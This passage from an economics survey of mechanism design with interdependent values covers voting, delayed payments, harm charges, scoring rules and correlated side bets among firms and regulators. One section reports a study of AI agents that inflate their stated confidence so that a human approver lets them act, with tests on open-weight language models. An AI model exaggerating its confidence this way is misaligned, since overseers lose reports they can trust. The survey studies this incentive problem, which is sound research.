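Theorem 1 of Feng and colleagues covers any number of agents, any finite list of alternatives and signals of any dimension. Let $\mu_i^{ab}(s)$ be the amount by which agent $i$ values alternative $a$ above $b$. Valuations are smooth, and a slight change in an agent's own signal always breaks its indifference. Suppose that, wherever some agent is indifferent between two alternatives $a$ and $b$, there is an indifferent agent $i$ and another agent $j$ who satisfy two conditions:

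- Local interdependence: $\nabla_{s_j}\mu_i^{ab}(s) \neq 0$, so a small change in $j$'s signal can break $i$'s indifference.
- Local heterogeneity: either $j$ is not indifferent between $a$ and $b$, or $\nabla\mu_i^{ab}(s) \neq \lambda\,\nabla\mu_j^{ab}(s)$ for every $\lambda \geq 0$. The two agents then rank $a$ and $b$ differently at $s$ or at some point arbitrarily close to it.

Then every deterministic rule that meets the ex post standard is constant, except possibly at the edges of the signal range.

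In the example, the gradients of the two labs' values are $(1, \beta)$ and $(\beta, 1)$. Interdependence fails only if $\beta$ is 0, and heterogeneity fails only if $\beta$ is 1. The labs' values are additively separable, which made truthful rules easy to find when the designer could use payments. For instance, if $\beta$ is 0.5, paying each lab half of the other's result whenever R wins would make R worth $s_1 + s_2$ to both. The designer cannot align the gradients without payments.

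The problem can arise with only two agents, and they need not be the same two at every point. The theorem therefore still applies to a parliament where all members of a party have identical preferences, provided that the parties differ and care about each other's information. It holds even if agents can misreport their signals only slightly.

### A dictator's regret

When values are private, a designer can always meet the ex post standard by letting one agent decide, but this no longer works when values are interdependent. Suppose lab 1 decides alone. Its result is 0.2 and it expects lab 2's result to be 0 on average, so it chooses R. If lab 2's result is actually −0.8, R is worth −0.2 to lab 1, and lab 1 would have chosen S if it had known this.

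Lab 1 could ask lab 2 before deciding, but then lab 2 would have a reason to lie. If lab 2's result is −0.3, R is worth 0.05 to lab 1 and −0.2 to lab 2. Lab 1 would choose R if lab 2 answered honestly, but lab 2 can get S by reporting −1.

### Where truthful rules survive

With private values, the labs can use the rule "adopt R only if both want it", and neither gains by lying. With common values, they can choose whatever is best for both. Assignment problems are another exception, because people often care only about what they receive. *Efficient Assignment with Interdependent Values* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2012) is motivated by school places, where one family's information about a school affects how much other families want it.

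If two people must divide two objects, giving one object to one person settles who gets the other. Che and colleagues show that, for the kind of valuations they consider, only constant rules then meet the ex post standard. With a third person and a third object, a designer can always give object $c$ to person 3 and let person 3's information decide who gets $a$ and who gets $b$. Person 3 does not care who gets which, and so has no reason to lie. But no ex post rule can always avoid assignments that everyone involved would like to swap, even if the interdependence is very small. With two people, Che and colleagues find that a Bayes-Nash rule can avoid such assignments if the two have similar enough preferences. Feng and colleagues add that their own impossibility result can return if people also care about what others receive, as when students want rooms near their friends.

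Lotteries do not help with two alternatives, because each agent simply wants the highest possible chance of its preferred one. With three or more, an unattractive alternative can take the place of money. Feng and colleagues add an option P that is worth −1 to both agents. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the designer chooses R and P with probabilities

$$q_R = \frac{4 + 2s_1 + 2s_2}{11}, \qquad q_P = \frac{s_1^2 + s_1 s_2 + s_2^2}{11},$$

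and S otherwise. If lab 1 reports $r$ and lab 2 is honest, the derivative of lab 1's expected payoff with respect to $r$ is $2(s_1 - r)/11$. This is zero at $r = s_1$, where the payoff is highest, so honesty is best whatever lab 2's result is. The lottery is a costly way to get honest answers. When both results are 1, the designer imposes P, the worst option for both labs, 27% of the time.

### Coarse results

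Discrete signals can also restore truthful rules. Suppose each lab learns only whether its result is positive or negative, and all results are equally likely. A positive result then averages 0.5 and a negative one −0.5. If one lab's result is positive and the other's is negative, R is worth 0.25 to the lab with the positive result and −0.25 to the other. Each lab therefore wants R exactly when its own result is positive, so both can report honestly under a rule that adopts R if both results are positive. If one lab were a dictator, it would not regret its decision after hearing the other lab's result.

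Even when signals are discrete, a non-constant rule that gives everyone a reason to be truthful may not exist. *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) describes a jury of three. Each juror has a private signal, of guilt or innocence, and a private attitude, reluctant or eager. Reluctant jurors want to convict only if all three signals indicate guilt, while eager jurors want to convict if at least one does. Suppose the court does what the majority would want given all the reports. If a reluctant juror has the only guilty signal and the other two jurors are eager, the reluctant juror can prevent a conviction by reporting innocence. The paper proves that every non-constant rule for this jury gives some juror a reason to lie.

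The problem disappears with a different pair of attitudes, where some jurors want to convict if any two signals indicate guilt and others also insist that their own signal be one of the two. Honesty is then optimal ex post whether the court convicts when at least one, at least two or all three jurors want to.

### Voting on where to set a standard

Many committees choose a point on a scale, such as an interest rate or an emissions limit. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) studies committees whose members each want the chosen point to be as close as possible to their own ideal point, which depends on everyone's signals. For example, a board of five might choose between a strict (−1), medium (0) and lenient (1) standard. Each member's signal is a test result of either −1 or 1, and their ideal point is 0.4 times their own result plus 0.15 times each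 of the others'.

If all the results were public, one option, called the Condorcet winner, would beat each of the others in a majority vote. With three results of 1 and two of −1, the majority's ideal point is 0.4, so the medium standard wins. With four results of 1 and one of −1, the ideal point is 0.7, so the lenient standard wins.

A designer who asks for the results and picks the Condorcet winner gets honest answers ex post. By lying, a member of a minority of two could only make the split look like four to one, which would produce the extreme standard that member likes least. The board can also reach the same outcome by voting first between strict and lenient, and then between the winner and medium. The chair must announce the vote counts after the first vote, because members need to know whether the split was three to two or four to one. Gershkov and colleagues prove that if the chair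 announces only the winner, the board sometimes chooses the wrong standard.

This method fails if results can take any value between −1 and 1, because members can then exaggerate. Suppose the results are 0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.6, and the board can choose any point on the scale. The Condorcet winner is 0, the ideal point of the member with the middle result. The member with 0.6 would like 0.15, and it can move the outcome to 0.06 by reporting 1. Gershkov and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always select the Condorcet winner when values are neither purely private nor purely common. If losses are quadratic and signals are independent, this holds even under the Bayes-Nash standard.

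The board can reach a different outcome under the Bayes-Nash standard by having each member name a point and adopting the middle one. A member's proposal matters only if it is the middle one, so the member should assume that half of the others have higher results and half lower. If results are uniformly distributed, the member with a result of 0.6 should name 0.42, although its ideal point given only its own result is 0.24. The adopted point would beat any other in a vote among members who know only their own results.

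### What committees can still do

A committee without payments can often make good decisions if it accepts the Bayes-Nash standard. In the two-laboratory example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5, results are independent and uniform, and R needs both votes. A lab's vote matters only if the other lab votes for R, which is evidence in R's favor. In equilibrium, each lab votes for R if its result is above −0.2.

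| Arrangement | Ex post honest | Average value per lab |
|---|---|---|
| Always S or always R | yes | 0 |
| Lottery with option P | yes | 0.03 |
| Labs learn only the sign of their results; R if both are positive | yes | 0.19 |
| Lab 1 decides alone | no | 0.19 |
| R needs both votes | no | 0.22 |
| R whenever $s_1 + s_2 > 0$ (honest reports assumed) | no | 0.25 |

The vote achieves 86% of what full honesty would. Its weakness is that it depends on what the labs believe. If both results are −0.1, both labs vote for R and each loses 0.15. If lab 1 expected better results behind lab 2's votes for R, it would vote for R with even worse results of its own. Feng and colleagues therefore expect the outcomes of real votes and deliberations to be sensitive to what members believe about each other's information.

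Ballots also discard information, since a yes vote shows only that a result is above some cut-off. Li, Rosen and Suen (1999) find in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* that how much detail a voting procedure can convey depends on how much the members' preferences conflict. In their model, a committee still serves its average member better than any individual deciding on their own information.

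A standards body whose members all lean towards approval may need an unusual voting rule. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2024) give an example with nine members, each with a favourable or unfavourable signal. The members want approval if at least three signals are favourable, but the designer wants it only if at least five are. If approval requires five votes, a member with an unfavourable signal can affect the outcome only when exactly four others vote in favour. Four favourable signals are enough for that member to want approval, so it votes in favour too.

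Kattwinkel and Winter show that the best Bayes-Nash rule approves only if the number of favourable votes falls within a range. If the designer is much more cautious than the members, the range has an upper limit, and a unanimous vote in favour can lead to rejection. A member who hides an unfavourable signal then risks making the vote unanimous and losing the approval it wants. Ancient Jewish courts had a similar rule, under which a unanimous guilty verdict in a capital case led to acquittal.

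Members may also know something about each other's results, for instance if they have tested each other's products. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, considers a designer who wants to give a grant or a task to the person who would use it best. Everyone benefits somewhat from a better recipient, and some people can observe how good others would be. An ex post truthful rule that always picks the best recipient exists exactly when everyone is connected to at least one other person. To guarantee the right choice in every equilibrium, whatever people believe, at least two people must be able to observe everybody. The designer compares their reports and withholds part of the grant if they conflict. These results assume that, apart from wanting the grant themselves, everyone prefers a better recipient, so they do not cover a company that would lose business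 if a rival's better product became the standard.

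## Payments settled after outcomes are observed

The mechanisms described so far set the decision and the payments at the same time, based only on the agents' reports. But agents often learn later how the decision affected them. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) showed that a designer who waits for this information before settling the payments can always implement the efficient decision, even if values are interdependent and every agent has several test results.

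### Mezzetti's two rounds of reports

In the first round, each agent reports its signal, and the designer chooses the alternative $k$ with the highest total value according to the reports. The decision takes effect, and each agent observes its own payoff from it. In the second round, each agent reports this payoff, which the formula below calls $u_j$ for agent $j$. The designer then pays agent $i$ the sum of the payoffs that the others reported, minus a charge:

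$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} u_j - h_i(s_{-i}) .$$

The charge $h_i$ recovers some or all of the money. It depends only on what the others said in the first round, so agent $i$ cannot influence it.

Suppose that the others are honest in both rounds. Their second reports are then their true payoffs at the true signals, whatever agent $i$ said in the first round. Including its own payoff, agent $i$ ends up with

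$$v_i(k, s) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k, s) - h_i(s_{-i}) ,$$

which is the true total value of the chosen alternative minus a constant. Agent $i$ can affect only the choice of $k$. An honest report leads the designer to the $k$ with the highest total, so no lie can do better. Since this holds for every combination of signals, honesty is optimal ex post. It is not a dominant strategy, because an agent may want to lie if it expects somebody else to do so.

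Under VCG, the factory with the secret emissions test could cut its payment from 7 to 4 by claiming a clean result. Under Mezzetti's scheme, the factory pays 7 whatever it said about the test, because the neighbours report losses of 4 and 3 after it opens.

The scheme also works for the licence auction in which a licence is worth $p_i + c_i + c_j$ to firm $i$. Suppose the rival has $p = 0.4$ and $c = 0.3$, and the first firm has either $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$, or $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$. The first firm should win only in the first case, but no payment based on first reports alone could separate the two cases. Winning is worth 1.1 to the firm in both. If it loses, Mezzetti's designer pays it the rival's payoff, which is 0.9 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so it wants to win only in the first case. The rival's payoff provides the missing information because it depends on the first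 firm's $c$.

None of this contradicts the theorems of 2001 and 2006, which assume that payments depend only on what agents report before the decision takes effect. A longer working paper, *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti 2003), shows that no agent ever receives money on balance if the charge $h_i$ is set to the most that the others could get under any alternative and any signal of agent $i$. The designer can also make the payments add up to zero, but honesty is then optimal only under the weaker Bayes-Nash standard.

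### Whether to run a test at all

A regulator wants firms to run the right tests as well as report the results honestly. In 2002 Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki showed that efficient mechanisms with one round of reports give agents the wrong incentives to gather information when values are interdependent. Mezzetti showed that a second round of reports corrects these incentives.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyer 1 values it at 3 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, while buyer 2 values it at 2 if it is good and 1 if it is bad. Without a test, the object is worth 1.5 on average to either buyer. If buyer 1 runs a test, the object can go to buyer 1 when it is good and to buyer 2 when it is bad, which raises the average value to 2. The test is therefore worth 0.5 to society.

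In an efficient one-round mechanism, buyer 1 faces a price of 1.5. The test lets buyer 1 buy only good objects, for an average gain of 0.75, so it would pay 0.6 for a test that is worth 0.5. In the two-round mechanism, buyer 1 receives buyer 2's payoff whenever buyer 2 gets the object, so buyer 1's gain from the test is exactly 0.5.

This works because each agent receives the whole increase in total value. If the payments have to add up to zero, an agent in a group of $n$ keeps only $1/n$ of the increase on average, and therefore tests too little.

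### Objections to the second report

An agent's second report does not affect its own payment, because neighbours who were compensated for whatever losses they reported would exaggerate. But this means they also gain nothing by telling the truth. An angry neighbour might inflate its loss to punish the factory, and a friendly one might understate it in return for a small bribe. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this indifference a major weakness and propose a mechanism in which lying in the second round makes an agent strictly worse off.

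A fine can achieve this effect if it grows with the gap between the payoff an agent reports and the payoff the designer predicts from the first-round reports. If everyone was honest in the first round, an agent can avoid the fine only by reporting truthfully. But suppose the factory falsely claimed a clean test, so that the designer expects the first neighbour to lose 1 instead of 4. If the neighbour knew this, they would report a loss of 1 to avoid the fine, and the factory would benefit from its lie.

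It therefore matters who sees the first reports. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015) assume these reports stay secret and call this assumption crucial. They extend strict honesty to recurring decisions, such as a hospital's choice of outside experts to read its scans as the experts' efficiency and the difficulty of the cases change. Their proof requires that an agent's payoff depend only on the signals of the agents the designer selects, and that unselected agents get nothing.

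Jehiel and Moldovanu object that people may perceive their payoffs noisily and subjectively. Random errors alone don't weaken the incentive to be honest if agents care only about average payments. Mezzetti points out that the argument for honesty still holds when payoffs depend partly on chance. But a consistent bias can make lying worthwhile. If the neighbours overestimated their losses by half, the factory would expect to pay 10.5 for a gain of 9, and would understate its gain to stay shut.

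*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) adds that agents may be able to influence the payoffs and that the designer may be unable to verify them. Influence can be helpful, because a factory that must pay for its neighbours' losses has a reason to install filters after it opens. But it also has a reason to disguise where the pollution comes from.

In some cases the agents never learn their payoffs by experience. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give the example of an artwork whose value to its owner depends on how much other people admire it. They contrast this with employment, where a university finds out how good a lecturer is before it offers a permanent post.

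### Voluntary trade

Mezzetti's scheme also assumes that everyone has to take part, which is a problem when a seller and a buyer are free to walk away. Kunimoto and Zhang give an example in which each party $i$ has a signal $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, and the object is worth $\theta_i + \gamma_i \theta_j$ to that party, where $\theta_j$ is the other party's signal and $\gamma_i$ is between 0 and 1. They prove that in this example Mezzetti's scheme never gets every possible buyer and seller to take part without an outside subsidy.

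Suppose both $\gamma$'s are 0.5 and the signals are independent and uniform. The scheme pays each party the other's payoff, which costs 0.83 on average, and has to recover this through the charges. A seller with a signal of 1 never gains from trade, so would refuse to pay. A buyer with a signal of 0 would pay at most 0.5 on average. The remaining 0.33, which is four times the average gain from trade, has to come from another source.

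Mezzetti also describes a harsher scheme, which he calls "shoot the liar". The designer uses the first reports to predict each agent's payoff, and fines the other agents heavily if the actual payoff differs from the prediction. In his example, two bidders have independent, uniform signals, and the object is worth a bidder's own signal plus a fraction of the rival's. The bidder who reports the higher signal wins and pays the full predicted value. A bidder with a signal of 0.8 who reports 0.6 would save 0.2 if it won. But it has a 40% chance of losing, in which case the winner's payoff would differ from the prediction and the lying bidder would be fined more than 2.

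The seller captures the whole value, leaving honest bidders with no surplus. This is possible only if every profitable lie has some chance of being detected through someone else's payoff. In the licence auction above, a lie about $c$ would be detectable this way, but a lie about $p$ would not. Random errors in perceived payoffs would also put honest bidders at risk of being fined.

For trade between two parties, Kunimoto and Zhang found in 2022 that shoot the liar and Mezzetti's main scheme both produce efficient, voluntary trade if only one party has private information. If both parties do, shoot the liar sometimes works, but Mezzetti's main scheme never does in their example. *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2026) shows that an approximate version of shoot the liar makes voluntary trade approximately efficient under a condition on how the two parties'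 values depend on each other's signals. The paper also identifies when trade can be exactly efficient.

### Data in place of a second report

Instead of asking people how a decision has turned out, a designer can sometimes measure it. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, each agent $i$ has private preferences $\theta_i$ and private evidence about a state $\omega$, a fact that affects everyone's payoffs. After choosing the alternative $k$, but before settling the payments, the designer obtains an estimate $\hat\omega$ of the state from data. It then pays agent $i$

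$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(k, \hat\omega, \theta_j) + h_i .$$

Each term in the sum is what alternative $k$ would be worth to agent $j$ if the estimate were exactly right, given the preferences $j$ reported. The last term does not depend on agent $i$'s reports. Bergemann and colleagues call this mechanism data-driven VCG, and it does not require anyone to observe or report a payoff. The designer uses the data, not the reported evidence, to value the outcome, so an agent's evidence affects its payment only through the decision.

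In one example, two agents must agree on a number $x$, such as the level of a standard. Agent $i$ wants $x$ to equal $\omega + \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ reflects its own preference, and its loss is the squared distance between $x$ and that value. No payments based on reports alone can make honesty optimal ex post. With data-driven payments, each agent earns money for improving the estimate of $\omega$ and pays for moving $x$ towards its own preference. If agent 1's evidence moves the best estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, agent 1 earns 0.04 on average. If its $\theta$ differs from agent 2's by 0.2, it pays 0.01.

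Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal ex post if the data reveal the state exactly. It is also exactly optimal if the estimate is unbiased (right on average) and every agent's utility is linear in the state. Without linearity, an unbiased estimate can produce the wrong payments. Suppose damage rises with the square of $\omega$, the true $\omega$ is 0.5, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The squared estimate averages 0.26, while the true square is 0.25. Two independent estimates would solve the problem in this example, because their product averages 0.25.

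For other utility functions, the result is approximate. The most an agent can gain by lying shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that utilities and beliefs do not change too abruptly and that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the true state with enough data. Suppose that estimation errors never change an agent's expected payment for any alternative by more than $e$. Honesty would be best with perfect payments, so lying can gain the agent at most $2e$. Under slightly stronger conditions, the possible gain shrinks essentially as fast as the estimation error.

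The approach has two limits. It fails if agents' payoffs depend directly on one another's preferences, and not just on the state, because an agent's report would then enter the calculation of the others' payoffs. The designer may also need data about alternatives it did not choose. Suppose one advertiser values a click at 2 and would get clicks from 10% of viewers, while another values a click at 1 and would get clicks from 30%. The second should get the space, because it would gain 0.3 per viewer and the first would gain 0.2. But if the winner pays the rival's value of 1 for each click, the first advertiser can exaggerate its click rate, win, and gain 0.1 per viewer. It ought to pay the 0.3 per viewer that the second would have gained, but the designer cannot work out that amount from clicks on the first advertisement. It would need data from elsewhere, such as other auctions, on how often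 people click on the second.

### A harm charge for firms A and B

A licence for a harmful product avoids this second limit, because a product that stays off the market does no harm. The firm in the running example values the licence at $p - 0.2h$, and the public bears the other $0.8h$. Suppose the regulator can measure the harm after the product has been on sale, and charges the firm 0.8 times the result. The licence is then worth

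$$p - 0.2h - 0.8h = p - h$$

to the firm, exactly what it is worth to society. Firm A would gain 0.10 from the licence and takes it. Firm B would lose 0.10 and does not apply. The regulator doesn't have to ask either firm anything.

The menu of prices between two tests led to the same decisions, but only if the firm had not yet run the second test and the regulator knew the distribution of that test's results. The harm charge needs neither condition. It also works if dangerous features make the product more profitable, a case in which the menu failed. If the firm then values the licence at $p + 0.2h$, a charge of 1.2 times the harm again leaves it with $p - h$. The regulator must still know how the firm and the public share the harm.

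### Noise, delay and limited funds

Random measurement errors do not affect these decisions if the firm cares only about average payments. If firm A's measured harm were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, it would pay 0.16 or 0.48, still 0.32 on average. But a firm that dislikes risk might turn down a licence it should take.

The table shows what happens when the average charge is wrong. As before, $p$ and $h$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

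| Arrangement | Firm A's gain from a licence | Firm B's gain from a licence | Wrong decisions | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.8 times the harm | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.167 |
| Regulator detects 70% of the harm | 0.20 | 0.12 | 12% | 0.157 |
| Payment after five years, without interest | 0.22 | 0.17 | 15% | 0.151 |
| Charge of at most 0.4, steady harm | 0.10 | 0.22 | 10% | 0.153 |
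| Charge of at most 0.4, rare accidents | 0.26 | 0.26 | 20% | 0.140 |
| Flat fee of 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.140 |

If the regulator knows that it detects 70% of the harm on average, it can divide the charge by 0.7. This correction fails if the firm can lower the detection rate, and the charge gives the firm a reason to try.

The third row assumes that the firm discounts future payments by 10% a year, so it values a payment due in five years at 62% of its amount. Interest at the same rate would restore the incentive. But the firm may no longer exist in five years, and its managers may expect to have left by then.

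A limit on the firm's payment, whether it comes from a shortage of money or a legal maximum for fines, is harder to correct. If harm accumulates steadily, a limit of 0.4 affects only products with harm above 0.5. Firm B's product is one of them, so the firm would now take the licence. The limit does more damage if $h$ is the probability of a single accident that costs society 1. The regulator would have to charge 0.8 after an accident but can collect only 0.4, so every firm expects to pay half of what it should. Measuring the harm then has no advantage over a flat fee in this example.

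The regulator could require a deposit of 0.8 and return whatever the firm does not owe. This would also deal with firms that disappear, but it would shut out firms that have good products but cannot raise the money. Compulsory insurance would let small firms take part, but the insurer cannot see $h$ either. If it charges every firm the same premium, this works like a flat fee.

### What a small amount of data can elicit

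Sometimes a regulator needs to know what a firm believes about a product before it goes on sale. The regulator may be able to run a few tests of its own, but too few to estimate the risk. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a regulator can learn by tying payments to such data. Suppose a company has tested a drug and formed a belief about $\theta$, the fraction of people for whom it works. The regulator can't check the company's study, but it can try the drug on one randomly chosen patient. Let $x$ be 1 if the drug works for this patient and 0 if it doesn't.

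The agency can use a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to its forecast and what then happens. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecaster maximises its expected payment only by reporting its true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, which subtracts the squared error of the forecast. If the company reports $\mu$ and receives $1 - (\mu - x)^2$, and its belief about $\theta$ has mean $m$, its expected payment is

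$$1 - m(1 - m) - (\mu - m)^2 .$$

This is highest at $\mu = m$. A company that expects the drug to work for 60% of people would receive 0.76 on average by saying so, and 0.72 by reporting 80%. One patient's outcome gives the agency very little information about the drug, but it is enough to make the company reveal its average estimate.

A trial on one patient cannot reveal how certain the company is. Suppose one company is sure that $\theta$ is 0.5, while another thinks that 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. Both expect the trial to succeed with probability 0.5, so both would give the same answer under any payment scheme. With two patients, the agency can also ask for the probability that the drug works for both. The first company should answer 0.25 and the second 0.34. Subtracting the square of the mean gives variances of 0 and 0.09, so the agency also learns the variance, and therefore whether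 the company claims to know $\theta$ for certain.

Azrieli and colleagues prove that a regulator can elicit what the firm expects the data to look like, and nothing else about the firm's belief. The payments depend only on the firm's report and the data, so the firm has no reason to care about any other feature of its belief. When the data have finitely many possible outcomes, the regulator can therefore elicit the firm's average estimate of a quantity if and only if the data provide an unbiased estimate of it.

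No finite number of trials can elicit the median or the most likely value of $\theta$. For example, a company that is sure $\theta$ is 0.5 has a median of 0.5, while a company that gives a two-thirds chance to 0.4 and a one-third chance to 0.7 has a median of 0.4. Both expect a single trial to succeed with probability 0.5, so payments based on one trial give them the same incentives. More trials would distinguish these two beliefs, but for any finite number of trials, there are other pairs of beliefs that the outcomes cannot distinguish.

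In other settings, one observation is enough to elicit a whole belief. Suppose an army's tanks have serial numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an analyst has a belief about how many there are. The regulator will see the number of one random tank. If $P(k)$ is the analyst's probability of the regulator seeing number $k$, then the analyst's probability that there are exactly $k$ tanks is $k\,[P(k) - P(k+1)]$. A payment scheme that elicits every $P(k)$ therefore elicits the analyst's whole belief about the number of tanks.

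Some kinds of noise in the data don't reduce what a regulator can elicit, but they can make the payments larger. Suppose the agency misreads one trial in five. It can correct for this by counting an apparent success as 4/3 and an apparent failure as −1/3, which is right on average. The quadratic score still elicits the mean, but its payments vary over a range two thirds wider than before. If the law limits the payments, the agency may have to scale them down to stay within the limit, which weakens the incentive.

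### When the scored report also decides approval

Scoring rules work for a forecaster who cares only about the score. A firm that wants a licence also cares about what the regulator does with the forecast. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this conflict for AI agents that must report how confident they are before a person allows them to act. An agent whose true probability of success is $p$ reports $r$. Its Brier score has weight $w_C$, and approval has weight $w_A$. If the chance of approval equals the reported probability, the agent maximises

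$$-w_C (r - p)^2 + w_A\, r ,$$

and so reports $r = p + w_A / (2 w_C)$, or 1 if that is lower. A larger weight on the score reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

With a fixed threshold, the agent exaggerates only when its true belief falls below the threshold. Suppose a regulator approves products that are at least 90% likely to be safe, and a licence is worth 1 to the firm. A firm that believes the probability is 70% would lower its expected score by 0.04 if it reported 90%. To deter it, each unit of the score must be worth at least 25. For a firm at 88%, each unit must be worth at least 2,500, and this minimum grows without limit as the firm's belief approaches the threshold. The regulator could raise the threshold to allow for the exaggeration, but it would have to know how much each firm values the licence.

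Exaggeration is also hard to detect. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many observations. An experiment with three families of open-weight language models confirmed their main predictions.

Earlier work found similar conflicts when forecasts guide decisions. According to Lovén and colleagues, Yiling Chen and co-authors showed in 2014 that a decision maker can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by the probability of the option it chose. A regulator using this method would have to license products that look unsafe, perhaps 1% of the time, and multiply the scores in those cases by 100. The method works only for forecasters with no stake in the decision, and a firm always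 has a stake in its licence.

The harm charge doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't reward accurate forecasts. It gives the firm the public's stake in the decision, so the firm's wish for a licence no longer conflicts with the regulator's aim. A regulator who needs the forecast itself could pay an outside laboratory using a scoring rule, provided the laboratory gains nothing from approval.

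## Payments based on what other agents report

A regulator that cannot measure outcomes can sometimes check one firm's report against another's. This works if the firms' results are correlated, because each firm's own result then affects what it expects the others to report. The regulator can offer a bet on those reports that breaks even for an honest firm and loses money for one that lies.

### A side bet between two firms

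Suppose two firms have tested similar products, and each test comes out good or bad. Whatever its own result, each firm believes that the other's matches it with probability 0.8. A firm could gain up to 1 by misreporting. The regulator therefore adds a side bet to its usual rules. Each firm wins $x$ if the two reports match and pays $4x$ if they differ. If the other firm is honest, an honest firm and a liar expect

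$$0.8x - 0.2 \cdot 4x = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2x - 0.8 \cdot 4x = -3x .$$

If $x$ is one third, a lie costs 1 on average, which cancels the largest possible gain. The bet costs the regulator nothing on average.

A weak correlation requires a much larger bet. If the results match with probability 0.51, a fair bet pays $x$ on a match and costs $1.04x$ otherwise, and a liar loses only $0.041x$ on average. To deter a lie that would gain the firm 1, $x$ must be about 24.5. An honest firm then has a 49% chance of paying 25.5.

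The bet meets only the Bayes-Nash standard. If a firm with a good result learned that its rival was about to report a bad one, it could win $x$ by lying and would lose $4x$ by telling the truth. The reports must therefore stay secret until both firms have submitted them.

The 2001 theorem on efficient decisions assumes independent signals, so it does not rule this out. With correlated signals, two firms that send the same report can expect different transfers, and the designer can use this difference to tell them apart.

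### Crémer and McLean's entry fees

Economists first used such bets to raise revenue. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take the buyers' entire gain from trade. The seller starts with an auction in which honesty is optimal ex post and adds an entry fee that depends only on what the other buyers report. A buyer cannot change their own fee, so honesty remains optimal.

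Suppose two buyers' results match with probability 0.8, and a buyer expects to gain 0.3 from the auction if its result is good and nothing if it is bad. The seller charges the buyer 0.4 if the other buyer reports a good result and pays it 0.1 if the other reports a bad one. The average fee is 0.3 for a buyer with a good result and zero for a buyer with a bad one, so the buyer expects no net gain in either case.

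Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed exactly when a seller can do this. Under the Bayes-Nash standard, the condition is convex independence, which means that the belief about other agents that follows from one signal is never a weighted average of the beliefs that follow from other signals. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) notes that the result has a geometric proof. If each belief is a point in space and one point lies outside the shape spanned by the rest, a plane separates it from them. The plane's coefficients describe a bet that, on average, breaks even for an agent with that point's signal and loses money for an agent with any other signal.

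Honest reporting requires less than full extraction does. Suppose a firm with a good, medium or bad result expects its rival to report a good result with probability 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, respectively. The medium firm's belief is the average of the other two, so any bet on the rival's report that breaks even on average for a medium firm also breaks even or makes money for at least one of the others. Because the three beliefs differ, a scoring rule like the Brier score can still elicit them, but the regulator cannot also make every honest firm break even.

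### Several results on a continuous scale

In *Efficient Design with Multidimensional, Continuous Types, and Interdependent Valuations* (2004), Johnson, Miller and colleagues apply this idea to agents who each have several test results. They assume only that any two different lists of results would lead an agent to different beliefs about the other agents' results, a condition they call stochastic relevance.

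The designer pays each agent according to the logarithm of the probability that its report implied for what the others then reported. Let $f(z \mid t)$ be the probability density of the others' results $z$ when the agent's own results are $t$. If the agent reports $a$ instead, its average score changes by

$$E\!\left[\log \frac{f(z \mid a)}{f(z \mid t)}\right] \;<\; \log E\!\left[\frac{f(z \mid a)}{f(z \mid t)}\right] \;=\; \log 1 \;=\; 0 .$$

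The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is less than the logarithm of the average. A truthful report therefore gets the highest score, however many results it lists.

The score is flat at its peak, so a very small lie barely lowers it but may shift the decision in the agent's favour. Suppose a lie of size $d$ gains the agent $d$ and lowers its score by $Kd^2$, where $K$ measures the size of the payments. The agent's best lie is then $1/(2K)$, or 0.01 if $K$ is 50. Larger payments make the lie smaller but do not eliminate it.

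Johnson and colleagues prove that, with three or more agents, transfers that add up to zero can make honesty as close to each agent's best choice as the designer likes, if the others are honest. A third agent is needed because an agent's payment must not depend on the report of whoever funds it. The result covers any decision rule under which agents' payoffs vary continuously with the reports. A licence that the regulator either grants or refuses doesn't meet this condition, but the regulator could grant it with a probability that rises gradually near the border between refusal and approval. A follow-up paper, *Mechanism Design with Multidimensional, Continuous Types and Interdependent Valuations* (Miller, Pratt and colleagues, 2006), shows that a slightly stronger correlation produces an exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which all reports are nearly truthful.

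None of these bets can elicit a result that doesn't change a firm's beliefs about the others. A firm that discovers a flaw peculiar to its own product learns nothing about its rivals' tests, however much harm the flaw may do. Zvika Neeman raised this problem for revenue extraction in 2004. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that it is the typical case. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) report in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* that other economists reached the opposite conclusion using a topological definition of "generic".

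### Informational size

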